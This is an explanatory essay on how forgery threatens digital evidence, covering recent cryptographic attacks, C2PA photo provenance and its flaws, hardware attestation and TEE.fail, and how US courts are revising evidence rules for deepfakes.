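Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker has to do, so losing half the bits makes an attack far more than twice as easy. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original strength but remove much of the scheme's appeal. According to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew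 the scheme. Nobody had deployed it, and the attack does not affect the other candidates.

Google DeepMind's findings of November 2026 concern RSA with 1,024-bit keys, an older scheme that people have used in practice. In September, another group had already forged signatures under such keys without recovering the private key (TechSpot, *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, 2026). Two DeepMind agents repeated the experiment in under four days, using the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core, compared with 1,380 before (Antipov, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, 2026). The forger also needs extensive access to the signing system, which the agents simulated in software.

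A second DeepMind paper estimates that the cost of factoring each additional 1,024-bit key could fall about thirtyfold after expensive shared preparation. Nobody has run the method yet. The researchers reported no attacks on live systems, and keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

NIST has long advised against making new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows people to check old ones. This is a problem for archives because someone who can forge such a signature today can also put an old date on the document. An old signature is better evidence if an independent party has held a copy of the signed file since before forgery became practical.

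In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking the type of mathematical problem behind two standards now replacing RSA, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for exchanging encryption keys. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would take vastly more computation against these standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that some systems have begun to use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates, and advises their operators to take no immediate action.

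| Signature scheme | Use | Effect of the published findings |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Never deployed | Key strength halved, and designers withdrew it |
| RSA with 1,024-bit keys | Obsolete, but old signatures remain | Forgery is cheaper and possible in some settings |
| RSA with 2,048-bit or longer keys | Widely used | No practical break, but lower security estimates for some uses |
| ML-DSA | Early use for software and certificates | No practical attack |

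The table covers only published findings. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the government's warnings to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the November papers. The agencies named no algorithm, and no public evidence supports rumours that AI has broken RSA-2048, according to *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell which schemes the unpublished findings weaken, or by how much.

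The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends continuing the move to the new standards and designing systems so that their owners can replace a scheme quickly. It also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. If a payment order needs a signature from each of two such schemes, a forger who breaks one still has to break the other. But if the director keeps both private keys on one phone, a thief who can unlock the phone can produce both signatures.

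## Hardware that signs what it records or runs

A signature made with the director's phone shows that somebody unlocked the phone and approved an order. Some devices also hold private keys that work without anyone's approval. Such a key sits inside a chip, often installed at the factory, and the chip uses it to sign statements about what the device recorded or which program it ran. This is called hardware attestation. A camera can attest that it took a photograph, and a processor can attest that it loaded a particular program.

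An insurer that receives a picture of a dented car can't reliably judge by eye whether it is real. In a test by Tan and colleagues, people caught only about half of the fakes from the best generator. If a camera signed the picture, the insurer can check the signature instead. A fraudster then has to steal a camera's key or get a real camera to sign a false picture.

### How a photograph gets its signature

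Content Credentials is an industry standard for attaching signed provenance information to media files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes it. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Canon, Leica and Nikon among the devices that use it.

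The signed record attached to a file is a manifest. C2PA (2025) explains its parts, and the picture of the dented car would acquire one as follows:

1. **Capture.** The camera's sensor turns light into raw values and sends them to an image processor, which makes a viewable picture.
2. **Statements.** The camera's software writes statements about the file, such as the time and the camera model. Every manifest must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash of the file, which ties the manifest to this picture and no other.
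3. **Signing.** The camera signs the statements with its private key. It adds a certificate, in which an authority vouches for the matching public key.
4. **Editing.** If the claimant crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program signs a new manifest that lists the original as an "ingredient".
5. **Checking.** The insurer's software, called a validator, recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones.

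If every check succeeds, the insurer knows that somebody used a trusted key to sign these statements, and that nobody has since changed them or the parts of the file that the hash covers. The statements can still be false. C2PA states that Content Credentials do not indicate whether provenance information is "true", and Young and colleagues add that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

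### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon brought Content Credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. The service was mainly for media organisations and creators who, Nikon said, need "a high level of trustworthiness in their work". Nikon suspended the service nine days later, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned a Nikon Z6III, discovered that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure function, which merges several frames into one picture. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, Horshack copied a file from a camera without Content Credentials onto the Z6III's memory card and merged it with a neutral frame, such as a black one. A black frame adds nothing visible, so the camera signed a result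 that looked like the copied picture. With more effort, he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

The camera's software produced and signed the file without checking that every frame came from the camera's own sensor, so Horshack did not need to steal the key or break the cryptography.

Suspending the service did not stop the false signatures. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, cameras with a certificate could go on signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's online service. Later in September, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Honest photographers also lost the proof attached to their genuine pictures, because a validator cannot identify which signatures were misused.

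Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for the revocation. The standard software contained code for this check but did not run it by default. When Horshack switched it on, his pictures failed, as they should have. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates Nikon's revocation of the certificate to November 2025. It reported in April 2026 that one of Adobe's validators still accepted the signature on an AI image, while another validator, Verifieddit, rejected it. Neither notified the user of the revocation.

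### Screens, staged scenes and stripped files

Nikon could fix its multiple-exposure function, but a camera that works properly can also sign a misleading picture. The simplest way is to photograph a screen. A claimant can generate a picture of a dented car, show it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor. The signature is valid because the sensor did record that light.

As an invented example, suppose 80% of honest claimants send the insurer a signed photograph, while only 2% of fraudsters can. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 40 for the claim that the car is dented. If half the fraudsters learn to photograph a monitor, the ratio falls to 1.6, even though the key is still safe and the camera still works as designed.

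YouTube labels videos with suitable credentials "Captured with a camera", but concedes that someone could get the label by recording another screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a display. A forger therefore has to put something solid in front of the lens, which takes more effort than opening a picture on a monitor. As of December 2026, Sony's system covers still images but not video.

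Depth data does not show whether a scene was staged. An insurance claimant could damage the car door with a hammer, or photograph a neighbour's damaged car of the same model. The film-makers who staged the naval battles of 1898 with toy boats could have produced validly signed footage if they had had a signing camera. To detect this kind of fraud, the insurer has to inspect the car or find another witness.

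Many genuine pictures also lose their manifests on the way to the viewer. Websites usually shrink and recompress uploads, and a site whose software does not support the standard can discard the manifest when it does this. For example, the blogger Goedecke says that an image sent as a Facebook message arrives without its manifest. C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms commonly remove or corrupt manifests. It proposes keeping a copy of the manifest in an online store and hiding a watermark in the picture that links to the copy. A fingerprint, a short code calculated from how the picture looks, can also be used to find the copy. Because fingerprints find near matches as well as exact ones, C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

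Manifests are still rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a tally by a standards body for the news industry, found them on 15 of the 6,845 images (0.22%) in its July 2026 sample. If genuine pictures carry manifests at that rate and fakes never do, a genuine picture is 0.998 times as likely as a fake to lack one, so the insurer learns almost nothing from a missing manifest. If 90% of genuine pictures carried manifests, the ratio would be 0.1, and a missing manifest would count against a picture as much as a voice that sounded wrong did in the payment example.

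Legislation may raise the share. Young and colleagues describe a Californian law that, as it stood in January 2026, requires large platforms to preserve such data from January 2027 where technically feasible. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders for sale in the state must give users the option to add it. The law also covers older kinds of metadata if a recognised standards body has adopted them. Young and colleagues worry that platforms will therefore display signed manifests alongside unsigned information that anyone can edit.

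### The April 2026 security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues describe their study as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. Another, Krawetz, runs the forensics site Hacker Factor and was already a prominent critic of C2PA. They found only two kinds of protection promised in the specifications and named three more that any such system needs.

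| Protection | Promised by C2PA? | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|
| A validator detects changes to the signed statements | Yes | Validators need not check for revoked certificates, so a compromised key can sign false statements |
| A validator detects changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | A compromised key can sign an altered file |
| Camera and validator agree on the time of signing | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
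| Validators agree with one another | No | Approved validators gave opposite verdicts on the same file |
| A validator detects changes anywhere in the file | No | An attacker can alter unprotected parts, including the location on some files |

The timestamp is weak because the camera signs the picture before an outside authority signs a statement of when that signature existed. The camera's signed data therefore doesn't refer to the authority's statement, so an attacker can remove the statement and attach another. Golaszewski and colleagues found this with formal methods, modelling the exchange of messages mathematically and searching the model for attacks. An honest authority certifies only the current time, so the obvious use of the attack is to make an old picture look recent, for example by passing off a photograph of last year's flood as one taken yesterday.

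To protect privacy, the standard lets a camera leave some data outside the hash so that a photographer can delete it later without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location unhashed. The researchers replaced it with a false one, which an approved validator displayed without a warning.

Privacy also explains why checking for revoked certificates is optional. The standard lets validators check only by asking the certificate authority about a particular certificate, which can reveal to the authority that somebody is examining a picture from that signer. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer a method the standard forbids, in which validators download the whole list of revoked certificates so that nobody learns which one they looked up.

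Signatures can also expire. An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. C2PA says anyone holding the file can prevent this problem by adding a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires, which shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. A witness with a picture on an old phone probably won't do this, though an archive can do it routinely.

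The researchers conclude that the standard achieves none of these five protections, which is harsher than their evidence supports for the first two. Those two failures depend mainly on a compromised key. Someone without a trusted key still cannot alter a signed statement unnoticed, which stops most casual forgers. But the Nikon case shows that one flaw can compromise an entire camera model at once. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specifications, from January 2026, include some of the changes they suggested. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the rest.

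### Manifests that contradict watermarks

A forger can mislead people without a compromised key if the rules let signers omit information. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, added an AI watermark to each, and signed them with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. The manifests were valid because the standard does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image. A validator accepted the signature, while a watermark detector, working separately, identified the same picture as AI-generated.

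The researchers propose running both checks and comparing the results. This sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies that were compressed, cropped or degraded to resemble screenshots. However, the test used only one generator and one watermark, whose contents the researchers knew. They had also issued the signing certificates themselves, so a validator that required signers to be on C2PA's trust list would have flagged the signer as unknown. They argue that this doesn't matter, because a trusted signer could omit the same information.

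Comparing the two signals catches only forgers who leave a watermark in place. A conflict between the signals doesn't prove fabrication, since retouching a real photograph with an AI tool can add a watermark.

### Origin is what the standard was built to show

C2PA's defenders fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the standard was never meant to separate true pictures from false ones. People can still produce misleading pictures by photographing a screen or staging a crash, but C2PA doesn't claim to prevent that. It describes the standard as a complement to fact-checking and deepfake detection, and says it is no "cure-all for misinformation".

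A signature gives viewers confidence in a file's origin. If a broadcaster signs the clip of the minister's dinner, a forger can copy the broadcaster's logo but cannot produce its signature without its key. Viewers who trust the broadcaster can rely on the clip even if it reaches them through a stranger, provided the manifest survives. This doesn't depend on any claim about the camera, because the broadcaster vouches for the file itself.

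Golaszewski and colleagues accept that provenance is a useful, achievable step. They object partly to promotional material from the standard's supporters, which has sometimes implied more than the standard delivers. The defenders' reply also does not answer the group's findings about timestamps, locations and revoked certificates, because when and where a picture was taken, and with whose key, are questions about its origin.

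### Signing closer to the sensor

An insurer has no broadcaster to rely on and wants to know that the picture came from a lens, so it matters where in the camera the signing happens. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that in most phones and cameras, the link between the sensor and the processor is neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker with an openly sold adapter can feed video from a computer into that link. The processor treats it as sensor data, and the software signs it.

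Jang proposes that the sensor and processor first authenticate each other. The sensor then attaches a code to each frame that reveals any alteration, and numbers the frames so that nobody can replay an old one. A protected part of the processor produces the finished picture, signs it and protects the signing key. Jang notes that the security firm ElcomSoft undermined Canon's and Nikon's earlier authentication systems by extracting signing keys from the cameras' internal software.

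Apple went further in September 2026 with Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) argues that signing a photograph at the end of processing leaves it vulnerable to false data from the sensor link and to a compromised operating system. In Reference Image, the sensor instead signs the raw values immediately after capture. Gregory (2026) adds in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor creates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. Gregory works for WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

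The signed raw data stay on the phone as a "digital negative". If the photographer needs proof, the phone sends the negative to Apple's servers, which check the signature, process the picture just enough to make it viewable and sign the resulting reference image. The photographer can freely edit an ordinary copy, and anything removed from that copy remains visible in the reference image.

Apple also dates photographs differently. The phone collects a signed timestamp every 15 minutes on average and requests another after taking a picture. If the last timestamp before a photograph was from 2:02 p.m. and the next from 2:11 p.m., the photograph was taken between those times. The signed data includes both timestamps, which should prevent the substitution that Golaszewski and colleagues found in C2PA's design. If the phone has been offline for a day, the interval is much wider.

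Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so a photographer in a war zone can prove that a picture is real without revealing who took it. Schneier (2026) writes in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. This contradicts Apple's stated requirement that an outside observer cannot link two images to one device. Apple itself can presumably make some such link, because it can revoke all the photographs from one sensor as well as individual ones.

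A photograph of a screen may still get through, because its raw data come from a real sensor. Apple runs a private AI check on whether the raw data look like the output of its sensors, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this check detects photographs of screens.

Young and colleagues likewise think that an ordinary offline camera cannot add provenance that gives high-confidence results, and they recommend protected hardware inside the device. C2PA's approval programme now uses certificates that record how secure the signing environment was. If an insurer's validator displayed the difference, the insurer could give more weight to a camera with protected hardware than to an app on an ordinary phone.

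### How a processor attests to a program

Apple's servers turn the negative into a picture, so anyone relying on that picture needs to know that the servers did not alter it. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) excerpts Apple's announcement, in which the company promises that experts can examine the software that does the work. Examining the software is useful only if the servers run that same software, which attestation by a processor can show.

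A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to which program was loaded. The isolation is meant to keep out even the machine's owner and operating system. Suppose a hospital wants a rented server to analyse patients' scans without letting the server's owner see them. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. **A key from the factory.** The manufacturer puts a secret in each processor and certifies a public key that belongs to it.
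2. **Measurement.** As the processor loads the analysis program into the protected area, it calculates a hash of the code and its starting settings. This hash is the measurement. Changing one line of the program would change it.
3. **A fresh question.** The hospital sends the server a random number, to prevent it from replaying an old answer.
4. **The signed report.** The program creates a new pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the program's new public key.
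5. **Checking.** The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with that of the program its own experts examined. If they match, it encrypts the scans with the program's public key and sends them.

If nobody has broken the hardware, the hospital then knows that a genuine processor loaded exactly the expected program and that only this program can decrypt the scans. The server's owner can switch the machine off but cannot read the data or substitute another program without being detected.

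The measurement identifies a program but does not show that it works well. If the hospital's experts missed an error that hides small tumours, the processor will still attest to the faulty program. The measurement is also taken when the program loads, so an attacker who exploits a flaw while the program is running may leave the measurement unchanged. If somebody supplies the wrong patient's scans, the program will analyse them correctly and return a result for the wrong patient. Like a camera pointed at a screen, the processor cannot verify what it receives.

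### TEE.fail

The hospital's confidence depends on the attestation key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack named TEE.fail that extracted such keys from current Intel server processors. The attack used equipment costing under $1,000 and required physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

A protected program still stores data in ordinary memory chips outside the processor, so the processor encrypts the data before sending it there. In the systems the researchers attacked, writing the same data to the same place always produced the same encrypted result. They put a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. They could not read it directly, but the repetitions revealed enough about the processor's calculations for them to recover secret keys.

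With Intel's attestation keys, the researchers could forge attestations for Intel systems that had a valid signature and the expected measurement, even though the program was running without protection. Nvidia's system for protecting work on graphics processors relies on a protected main processor, so the researchers could also use forged Intel attestations to make unprotected Nvidia systems appear protected. On AMD systems, they recovered signing keys from a protected program, but not AMD's attestation key, which a separate secure processor holds. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

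Having to spend $1,000 on equipment would do little to deter a dishonest server owner. At a hypothetical extra charge of one dollar an hour for protected service, a single machine would recover that cost in about six weeks, not counting skilled labour. Guards and locked doors don't protect the customer, since the owner controls access to the building.

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen attestation key, but only after someone notices the theft. Customers then have to check for the revocation, which many validators did not do in the Nikon case.

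### Who made the device and who holds it

Attestation therefore shifts the need for trust to the manufacturer, which made the device and certified its key, and to whoever has physical possession of the device. A manufacturer usually serves thousands of customers and has a reputation to protect, though it could make a mistake or come under pressure from a government. The holder and their incentive to cheat vary from case to case.

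| Device | Who relies on it | Who holds it | What the holder could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's camera | Insurer | The claimant | An insurance payment |
| Staff photographer's camera | News agency | An employee with a career at stake | A striking picture |
| Server at a large cloud company | Hospital | A company with many other customers to lose | Patient data it could hardly sell openly |
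| Server rented from an unknown operator | Hospital | Someone the hospital may be unable to find | Patient data |

A signed photograph is weakest as evidence for the insurer, because the claimant controls the camera, the scene and the time available for tampering. The same model of camera produces better evidence when a staff photographer uses it, because the agency can identify and dismiss a cheat. A hospital using a large cloud company gets real protection against other customers and outside intruders, and some against a rogue employee who has no access to the hardware. TEE.fail suggests that the hospital would have to rely mainly on the company's honesty for protection against an attack by the company itself.

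### Attesting to many processors at once

Large AI models run on many graphics processors (GPUs), which makes attestation harder. Each GPU's report has to show that the GPU is genuine and runs approved internal software. The links between GPUs also need protection so that an attacker can't read or change data in transit. Whoever checks the reports also has to know that they all belong to the same job.

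Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs supported attestation for a server with eight GPUs, but did not encrypt the direct links between them. Nvidia designed the next generation, Blackwell, to encrypt those links. In January 2026, it announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, as its first product to extend this protection to an entire rack. It planned to begin deliveries in the second half of the year.

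In late 2026, multi-GPU attestation thus works for a whole server and is being extended to a whole rack. That is enough to run many large models for customers, but training a leading model can take tens of thousands of GPUs. A training run on 36,000 GPUs would fill 500 racks of 72 GPUs each and produce at least 500 attestation reports. Someone checking the run, perhaps to oversee an AI developer, would also need evidence showing how the racks were connected and that no other machines took part.

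## Institutional records and the courts

An institutional record, such as a bank ledger, a land register or a hospital chart, gets its weight from who kept it and when they wrote it. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for $1,200 in unpaid rent for March. The tenant plays a voicemail in which the landlord thanks her for the money. Her bank's ledger also records a $1,200 transfer to his account on 1 March. The ledger entry is much better evidence, even though the voicemail is in the landlord's own voice.

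### Why a ledger can outweigh a voicemail

The tenant could have cloned the landlord's voice at any time after the dispute began. The bank recorded the transfer before either of them knew there would be a dispute, so a forger would have had to plan ahead. The bank has to record every transfer and gains nothing if the tenant wins. The landlord's bank holds a matching entry, which a forger would also have had to change. An employee who falsified either ledger would risk prison.

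American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. They have long made an exception for business records if someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time of the event and the business regularly kept such records. The other side can still try to show that a particular record is untrustworthy.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance the tenant paid. If a tenant who paid is twice as likely to produce such a voicemail as one who didn't, the voicemail raises the probability that she paid from 50% to 67%. If the ledger would show the transfer in 999 of 1,000 cases in which she paid and in one of 1,000 in which she didn't, the ledger entry alone raises the probability from 50% to 99.9%.

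A bank records every transfer, so a missing entry is informative too, unlike a missing manifest on a photograph. With the same figures, a missing entry would cut the probability that she had paid by bank transfer to 0.1%.

Some institutions have a stake in what their own records show. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the US federal courts' evidence rules, discussed several such disputes in the papers for its May meeting. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man sued a casino after a scuffle with its security staff. He claimed that someone had inserted speech into the casino's surveillance footage and the police's body-camera footage, and pointed to a jolt of 2.44 seconds in the casino's video. A police administrator declared that the department could not add anything to its footage, and a forensic analyst vouched for the casino's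 files. The man did not rebut this evidence, and the judge, who had also watched the footage, rejected his claim. The ruling was reasonable on that evidence, but the casino was defending itself with footage it had kept.

### The bank's entry and the tenant's screenshot

The tenant would probably show the court a screenshot of the transfer on her phone. The screenshot looks like the bank's record, but it comes from someone who wants to win the case. An image generator can produce the same screenshot for a transfer that never happened, so it may be no stronger as evidence than the voicemail.

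People are poor at spotting forged paperwork, as Tan and colleagues found with receipts. Insurers also report more suspicious documents. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpted a Forbes article by Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner, who writes that the British loss adjuster McLarens reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in early 2023. He adds that the insurer Allianz warned of a similar jump in manipulated images, video and documents. He gives no absolute numbers for either company, and the number of suspected fakes can also rise because staff have started looking for them.

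Scans of identity documents have the same weakness, since AI can put any name and face on a picture of a passport. Most modern passports contain a chip that holds the owner's details and photograph, with a digital signature from the issuing state. A bank that reads the chip can use the signature to confirm that the state issued this information, which it can't do with a scan sent by the applicant.

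The remedy resembles a call-back. The landlord's lawyer can ask for the record from the bank itself, using contact details obtained independently.

American courts make institutional records easy to use. Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lists items that need no witness to authenticate them. A bank employee can certify a ledger extract in writing, and a sealed and signed public record needs no separate certification. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the committee's 8 to 1 vote in May 2026 to seek public comment on adding the records of federally recognised Indian tribes to the list. The Justice Department had argued that nobody reviews how the governments already on the list keep their records. Federal public defenders objected that defence lawyers would lose the chance to identify the official responsible for a record. The law thus accepts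 sealed records because of the issuing institution's standing, without measuring how often they are wrong.

### Chain of custody

Evidence from outside an institution's files needs a chain of custody, a record of who held it and when. In a guidance sheet, the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute advise judges to ask where suspicious evidence came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else supports it. Everyone who held a file had an opportunity to change it, so a gap in the record matters most when someone with the motive and skill to alter the file could have held it during that time.

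Daniel recommends examining the phone or computer that supposedly made the file. A genuine photograph sits among thousands of others with consistent dates and file names, and the operating system keeps its own records of when each file appeared and which program created it. If a screenshot shows a threatening message but the phone's message database, notifications and backups contain no trace of it, somebody has probably fabricated the screenshot.

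A forger would have to alter all these records consistently. But Daniel concedes that a photograph of a monitor can defeat this check too. He earns his living from such examinations, and they would probably cost too much for a dispute over $1,200.

### Timestamps and public logs

A trusted timestamp can show that a file existed before anyone had a reason to forge it. Suppose a landlord photographs the floor of a flat on the day a tenant moves in. His phone calculates the photograph's hash and sends only the hash to a timestamping service. The service signs the hash together with the current time. Two years later, he claims the tenant damaged the floor. If his photograph still matches the signed hash, it existed on the day she moved in, and nobody has changed it since.

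The court still has to trust the service, which could sign a false date or have its key stolen. A public append-only log reduces the need for trust because its operator can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. In a common design called a Merkle tree, the operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This final hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

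The operator publishes each new root, and outsiders keep copies. If the operator later altered an old entry or inserted a backdated one, the log would no longer match the roots that outsiders had kept. The landlord can prove that his photograph is in the log by supplying the hashes that link it to the root. For a log with a million entries, he needs only about 20 hashes. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose certificates that authorities have wrongly issued for websites.

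A log would also help when an institution has a stake in its own footage. Suppose a police force published a root for all its body-camera footage every night. If a man complained three weeks after his arrest, footage that matched the published root could not contain speech an officer had inserted after the complaint. An officer could still have switched the camera off or altered the footage before the force published the root.

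Neither a timestamp nor a log shows that a file is true. A photograph of somebody else's floor, for example, would get an equally valid timestamp. A timestamp also shows only that the file existed by a given date, which is why Apple's camera includes an earlier timestamp in its signed data.

The landlord could also generate ten pictures of the floor in different conditions, timestamp them all and later produce the one that suits his claim. The timestamp log would expose him if it listed all ten entries under his name, but not if it contained only anonymous hashes.

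### False material in a sound record

When the tenant made her transfer, she typed "March rent" in the reference field. The bank recorded her words accurately but could not know whether they were true. The ledger proves that she paid the landlord but not what the payment was for, since she might also have owed him $1,200 for a used car. Many institutional records contain statements like this. A hospital chart may repeat what a patient said about an accident, and a land register may list a sale that an impostor signed. Protecting these records from later changes also preserves any errors they contain.

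In *United States v. Hernandez*, an informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had the case dismissed. The docket, the court's public list of filings and rulings, contains neither the government's reason nor a ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. According to the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the details emerged in open court only in January 2026, when a federal court in Texas sentenced the informant, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice.

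Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI produced the false material, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed it. The case therefore illustrates a limit of careful record-keeping rather than what AI can do. Even if the government had documented everyone who handled the material after receiving it, that chain of custody would not have covered the period when the informant made or obtained it.

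### Authentication under Rule 901

A defendant who goes to trial can challenge a recording under Rule 901. The party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party claims. If the party does, the judge normally leaves the jury to decide whether the item is genuine.

The rule gives examples of sufficient evidence, such as testimony from a witness with knowledge of the item. Voice cloning has weakened some of these. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case in Virginia, one party claimed that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The court found the recording authentic because someone who knew the speaker's voice had identified it. Daniel Capra, a law professor who advises the committee, objects that deepfakes can deceive people who know a voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid's experiment with cloned voices supports his objection.

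State courts have similar rules, and two of them recently disagreed about whether to accept videos as evidence. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court ruled four to three that a family court should not have accepted videos that appeared to show an adult abusing a child. The furniture matched the real home, but the majority said that most fabricated videos use real details. It also noted that someone with technical skills had held the videos. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that anyone offering a video might now have to disprove a baseless claim of fabrication.

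*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, a case in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that had recorded the video. Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the conviction because her testimony about these details was sufficient and the defendant had offered only general examples of deepfakes, with no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

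Details in a video that match the real room are strong evidence against forgery by a stranger, who would probably get some of them wrong. They are nearly worthless as evidence against forgery by someone with photographs of the room, who could reproduce them about as reliably as a camera. The New York majority was therefore right to ask who had held the videos. But a person's technical skill alone is weak evidence of forgery, because so many people have enough skill to use a generator.

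### Draft Rules 901(c) and 707

The committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for claims that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence. The party making the claim would first have to present evidence that could support it. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Suppose a judge thinks a recording has a 30% chance of being genuine, but accepts that a reasonable juror could believe it. Under the present rule, the jury would hear it. Under the draft, the judge would exclude it if the opponent had presented the required evidence. If the judge's estimates were accurate, about three in every ten such recordings excluded would be genuine.

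Testimony from a witness who recognised the voice would not ordinarily meet the higher standard. The draft would also cover items that normally need no authenticating witness under Rule 902, such as newspapers.

The first requirement would stop lawyers from delaying a trial merely by calling a recording a deepfake, which would limit the liar's dividend. But the requirement becomes harder for honest challengers to meet as fakes improve. If a fake has no detectable flaw, the challenger needs other evidence, such as proof of having been in another city at the time, and an innocent person who was at home alone may have none.

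Draft Rule 707 concerns output that everyone acknowledges came from AI. For example, a police technician might run a face-recognition program and report a match without knowing how the program works. A human expert who gave the same opinion would have to meet the reliability standards of Rule 702, and Rule 707 would apply those standards to the program's output. The committee revised the draft in May after more than 70 written comments, and the new version ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system. If a party showed a jury a deepfake detector's score without an expert, Rule 707 would presumably apply to the score too.

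The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses Professor Imwinkelried's more drastic proposal to abolish the provision that lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system produces accurate results.

| Rule | What it covers | What the party offering the item must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901, in force | Items in general | Enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the item authentic |
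| Draft Rule 901(c) | Items for which the opponent has presented evidence of AI fabrication | That the item is more likely than not authentic |
| Draft Rule 707 | Acknowledged AI output offered without an expert | That the output will help the jury and rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied |

### The survey of federal judges

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges in January 2026 to help the committee decide whether courts needed a new rule. It reported in March that 15 of the 931 judges who responded had encountered a litigant who challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Of the judges who had not, 82% (745 of the 905 who answered the question) said they would require an initial showing from the challenger before looking into the claim.

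Of the judges who described that showing, about 42% wanted minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept an argument for suspecting a fake, and only 3% wanted expert evidence.

The 15 judges who had faced real challenges were less strict in practice. Eight judges had required an initial showing and nine had not, but these counts include two who had left the earlier question blank. Five of the 15 (33%) wanted new rules on deepfakes, compared with 55% of the judges without such experience. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

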